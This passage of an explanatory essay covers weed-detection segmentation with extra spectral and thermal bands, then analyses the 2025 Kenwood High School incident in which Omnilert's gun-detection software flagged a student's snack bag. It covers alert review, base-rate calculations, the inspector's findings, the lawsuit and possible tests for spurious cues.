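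Elsewhere the extra bands made little difference. Wang and colleagues looked for ryegrass in barley, a hard case because both are grasses. A SegFormer reached an IoU of 61.6% for the weed with five bands and 60.2% with visible colour. The review *Advancements in Weed Mapping* (2025) describes a test in soybean fields in which an ordinary camera gave 93.8% accuracy and a multispectral one 93.4%. Near Zurich, adding near-infrared to the colour image raised the mIoU of Milioto and colleagues' segmenter from 38.3% to 41.2%. The 11 channels calculated from the colours alone raised it to 48.4%, although they add no new information. They probably helped because the network was very small and had been trained on images from only one place.

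Extra bands also don't prevent distribution shift. Wang and colleagues designed their own five-band network, calibrated the camera against a reference panel and trained on pictures from three years. On pictures from the fourth year, the IoU for ryegrass was 54.4%, compared with 63.5% when the training pictures covered all four years. The IoU for barley changed little, at 83.2% and 84.7%. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to changes in how the weeds looked, how densely they grew and how they mixed with the crop.

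Thermal cameras measure temperature, not leaf colour. But Ranario, Mayanja and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enabling Plant Phenotyping in Weedy Environments using Multi-Modal Imagery* that a crop and a weed with enough water can have similar temperatures, as can plants and soil. A weed in the sun may also be much warmer than one of the same species in the shade a few feet away, so temperature could become a spurious cue for whatever happened to be growing in the shade. Thermal images can still be useful when combined with colour images. Zamani and Baleghi's system for rice fields separated weeds from rice more accurately when it used both.

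Ranario and colleagues wanted to measure the temperature of cowpea plants without the surrounding weeds. A segmenter outlined the cowpeas in the colour image, and an image generator turned that image into an artificial thermal one. A program then searched the real thermal image for the matching region so that it could transfer the outlines. The matching often failed late in the season, when leaves filled the picture and left few distinct shapes to match.

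## A school gun detector: a snack bag taken for a gun

On 20 October 2025, software that searches security-camera footage for guns raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was holding a bag of Doritos while he and three friends waited for a ride home after football practice. Safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police came and detained the students. This single error in everyday use gives much less information about why the software failed than the weed detectors' errors did. Those detectors failed on thousands of labelled test pictures, which allowed researchers to compare possible causes.

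### From the camera to the police

The school district introduced the software, Omnilert Gun Detect, in 2023. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described the plan to use it on 7,000 existing cameras as the country's largest deployment of its kind. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, and the district's own account in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), an alert goes through four stages:

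1. The software searches the footage for objects that resemble guns and estimates how likely a threat is.
2. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, monitoring staff at Omnilert, the company that makes the software, review the images.
3. Omnilert's staff forward the alerts that they do not dismiss to the school district.
4. The district's safety staff validate or cancel each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nobody should take further action if they cancel it.

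Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations too, but only for their information. The district's statement gives these times for the evening of the incident:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
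| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal reported an alert that colleagues had cancelled 11 minutes earlier. The inspector published the findings in November 2025, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, described them. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message with the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

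### What the students allege

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert*, a summary of the complaint by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, lists the defendants as the company Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials.

The inspector's findings agree with the district's account that staff cancelled the alert and that the principal then reported it. The Banner also reports as fact that police drew guns on Allen, and Allen told a local television station that they handcuffed him. Other details come from the complaint. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, recounts the allegation that eight officers arrived in at least six cars, then handcuffed and searched all four students. The students also allege that:

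- the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present
- the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active
- school officials knew that the system regularly produced false alerts
- officials used it with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", in words that Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes from the complaint.

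They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using the software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. The school district also defended the alert process but acknowledged problems with how staff handled the cancellation. Omnilert's position is compatible with a false positive, since the system relies on people to reject some alerts. That position does not address whether the software should have raised this alert or whether Omnilert's own reviewers should have stopped it.

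The inspector's findings partly support the students' case about procedures. Investigators found weaknesses that allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as active threats. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it provided no attendance records, so investigators could not verify this. The district retrained all administrators after the incident.

### Published figures

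The inspector found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. At these rates, if the software flagged 10,000 objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

The students cite the inspector's report to claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this claim does not follow from the report, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Whether a replica counts as a false positive depends on whether the detector is meant to find real guns or anything that looks like one. The police figure therefore does not measure precision, and neither does the 96%, which describes what reviewers did with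 the flagged objects.

The figures are even less useful for estimating recall, the share of visible guns that the software finds. Measuring recall requires knowing how many visible guns passed a camera without causing an alert. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its software was running but failed to identify the attacker's handgun before he fired. The student also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose limits related to camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has established these allegations, and one proven miss would not be enough to calculate how often the software misses guns.

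There appears to be no independent test of Omnilert's software with published rates of false alerts and missed guns. The Maryland Center for School Safety is studying weapon detection in public middle and high schools, but its published reports will leave out information about individual schools and school systems because state law protects it (MCSS, 2025). The study is therefore unlikely to provide these rates for Baltimore County.

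A Pennsylvania high school switched off a weapons detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras after it flagged binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

### Why most alerts would be false even with a good detector

Guns are so rare in schools that most of a detector's alerts can be false even if it makes very few mistakes per camera. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of Omnilert's software. Suppose a district has 7,000 cameras, and each causes one false alert every 1,000 days. Staff then see seven false alerts a day, or 2,555 a year. Suppose also that one camera films a real gun on one day each year, and the software has a 90% chance of detecting it.

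Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

P(gun | alert) = P(alert | gun) P(gun) / [P(alert | gun) P(gun) + P(alert | no gun) P(no gun)]

The 7,000 cameras record 2,555,000 camera-days a year, so P(gun) is 1 in 2,555,000 for any one camera on any one day. P(alert | gun) is 0.9 and P(alert | no gun) is 0.001. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by the number of camera-days turns the probabilities into yearly counts:

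P(gun | alert) ≈ 0.9 / (0.9 + 2,555) = 0.035%

About one alert in 2,800 (0.036%) is real, although the software gives no false alert on 99.9% of camera-days. A detector that never missed a gun would raise that share only to 0.039%. If cameras filmed ten guns a year instead of one, 0.35% of alerts would be real. Cutting false alerts a hundredfold, to one per camera every 274 years, would help more, but about 97% of alerts would still be false.

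At the assumed rate, the cameras would produce about 5,100 false alerts in two years. The Banner reports that Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, so the rate is at least plausible. The district says it has over 7,000 cameras, but the inspector counted 9,500, which would produce 9.5 false alerts a day at the same rate.

The rarity of guns also affects how to interpret the alleged 90% probability. If such scores were accurate, nine out of ten alerts with that score would show a gun. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required the police, so either such high scores are rare or they greatly overstate the danger. Label shift could make them overstate it. If half of a detector's training pictures contain guns, a score of 90% means that an image is nine times as typical of pictures with guns as of pictures without them. If only one in 100,000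 objects that students hold in front of a camera is a gun, the probability that the same image shows a gun is about 9 in 100,000. The proportion of Omnilert's training pictures that contain guns is not public, so label shift is only one possible explanation.

A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the software would also miss more guns. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a false alert does far less harm if a reviewer dismisses it than if it brings armed police.

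### What human review can and cannot fix

Reviewers can make an alert much more reliable. Suppose an alert must pass two reviewers in turn, each of whom rejects 99% of false alerts and accepts 95% of real ones.

| Stage | False alerts a year | Real guns a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 2,555 | 0.90 | 0.04% |
| After one reviewer | 25.6 | 0.86 | 3.2% |
| After two reviewers | 0.26 | 0.81 | 76% |

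The second row of this calculation assumes careful reviewers, and the third also assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If both look at the same blurred image, the second is more likely to repeat the first's error. The second review worked at Kenwood, where the district's staff rejected a false alert that Omnilert's reviewers had accepted. Real guns are so rare that a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would almost always be right, which makes it hard to tell whether a reviewer is careful.

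The principal's call bypassed the reviewers' decision. The inspector found that 15 people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. When many people receive an alert at once and each can call for help, one person's mistake can be enough to bring the police, whereas any one reviewer can stop an alert that has to pass several reviewers in turn.

Even a small chance of such a mistake adds up over thousands of alerts. If each of 15 recipients had a 1 in 100,000 chance of acting on a cancelled alert, 2,555 false alerts a year would lead to an unnecessary police response about once every two and a half years. With three recipients, it would happen about once every 13 years. The real chance of a mistake is unknown, but this supports the inspector's recommendation that the district review how many people receive alerts. The inspector also recommended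 that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. Another recommendation was that executive staff and police train twice a year.

These measures would make a mistaken call less likely, but would not stop one already made. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector's further finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers learn when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, a status check at 7:17 p.m. would have shown that the alert was no longer active.

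### Which cue misled the software

The published explanations differ on the details, so it is unclear whether the software had learned a spurious cue, such as a gun-like grip or a metallic reflection. An Omnilert spokesperson said the bag looked like a gun because of the lighting on it and other problems with the image. Allen disagreed when police showed him the picture. The inspector's report attributes the alert to "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and describes an unidentified item near the hip or pocket that extended slightly beyond the fingers. Matthews summarises the inspector's explanation as a combination of hand movement, the object's position and its reflective properties.

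These accounts are compatible if several cues contributed, but no public evidence shows which of them did. A person can look at the image and see a resemblance to a gun without knowing whether the network responded to the same thing. Several kinds of failure could have produced this alert:

- If the bag's visible outline matched that of a partly hidden handgun, the camera may not have captured enough detail to separate the two, as with the cans and cartons of the same colour at Plant B.
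- If most training pictures of a hand in that position contained a gun, the pose could have become a spurious cue.
- If the training pictures came mainly from bright indoor scenes, an outdoor camera after sunset would create a domain shift.

Each would need a different remedy. A closer or sharper view would help with the first, pictures of people holding phones and snacks in the same pose with the second, and evening footage from school cameras with the third.

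To find out, investigators could first run the original footage through the same version of the software to check that it raises the alert again. They could then change one thing in the footage at a time, as Zlotnikov and colleagues did with the backgrounds of COCO objects, and record how the score changes.

| Change to the footage | What a large fall in the score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Empty hand in the same pose | The object contributed |
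| Phone in place of the bag, in the same pose | Something particular to the bag contributed |
| Same bag without the bright reflection | The reflection contributed |
| Same bag, with the hand turned or raised | The position or angle contributed |
| Same student and bag in front of another background | The scene contributed |

If several of these changes each removed the alert, the software probably relied on a combination of cues. Investigators would also cut out the bag and put it back unchanged, to check whether traces of editing alone affected the alert. They would need to repeat the test with other people, bags and cameras, because one alert may not have the same cause as most others.

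The same method could test for racial bias. The inspector found that the system "did not show any bias", which The Banner attributes to the software looking only at a moving object and not considering race or gender. That explanation is weak support, because skin colour is present in the pixels even if nobody labels it, just as the background was in Waterbirds. Investigators could change only the skin colour in the footage, or compare how often the system falsely flags students from different groups under similar conditions. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

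The thousands of other alerts from Baltimore County would be better evidence of a general weakness than the Kenwood image, which became widely known because armed police responded. The false alerts would need to be compared with similar footage that caused no alert. If 60% of the false alerts showed a hand near the hip, this would suggest that the pose contributes to false alerts only if the share were much lower in the other footage.
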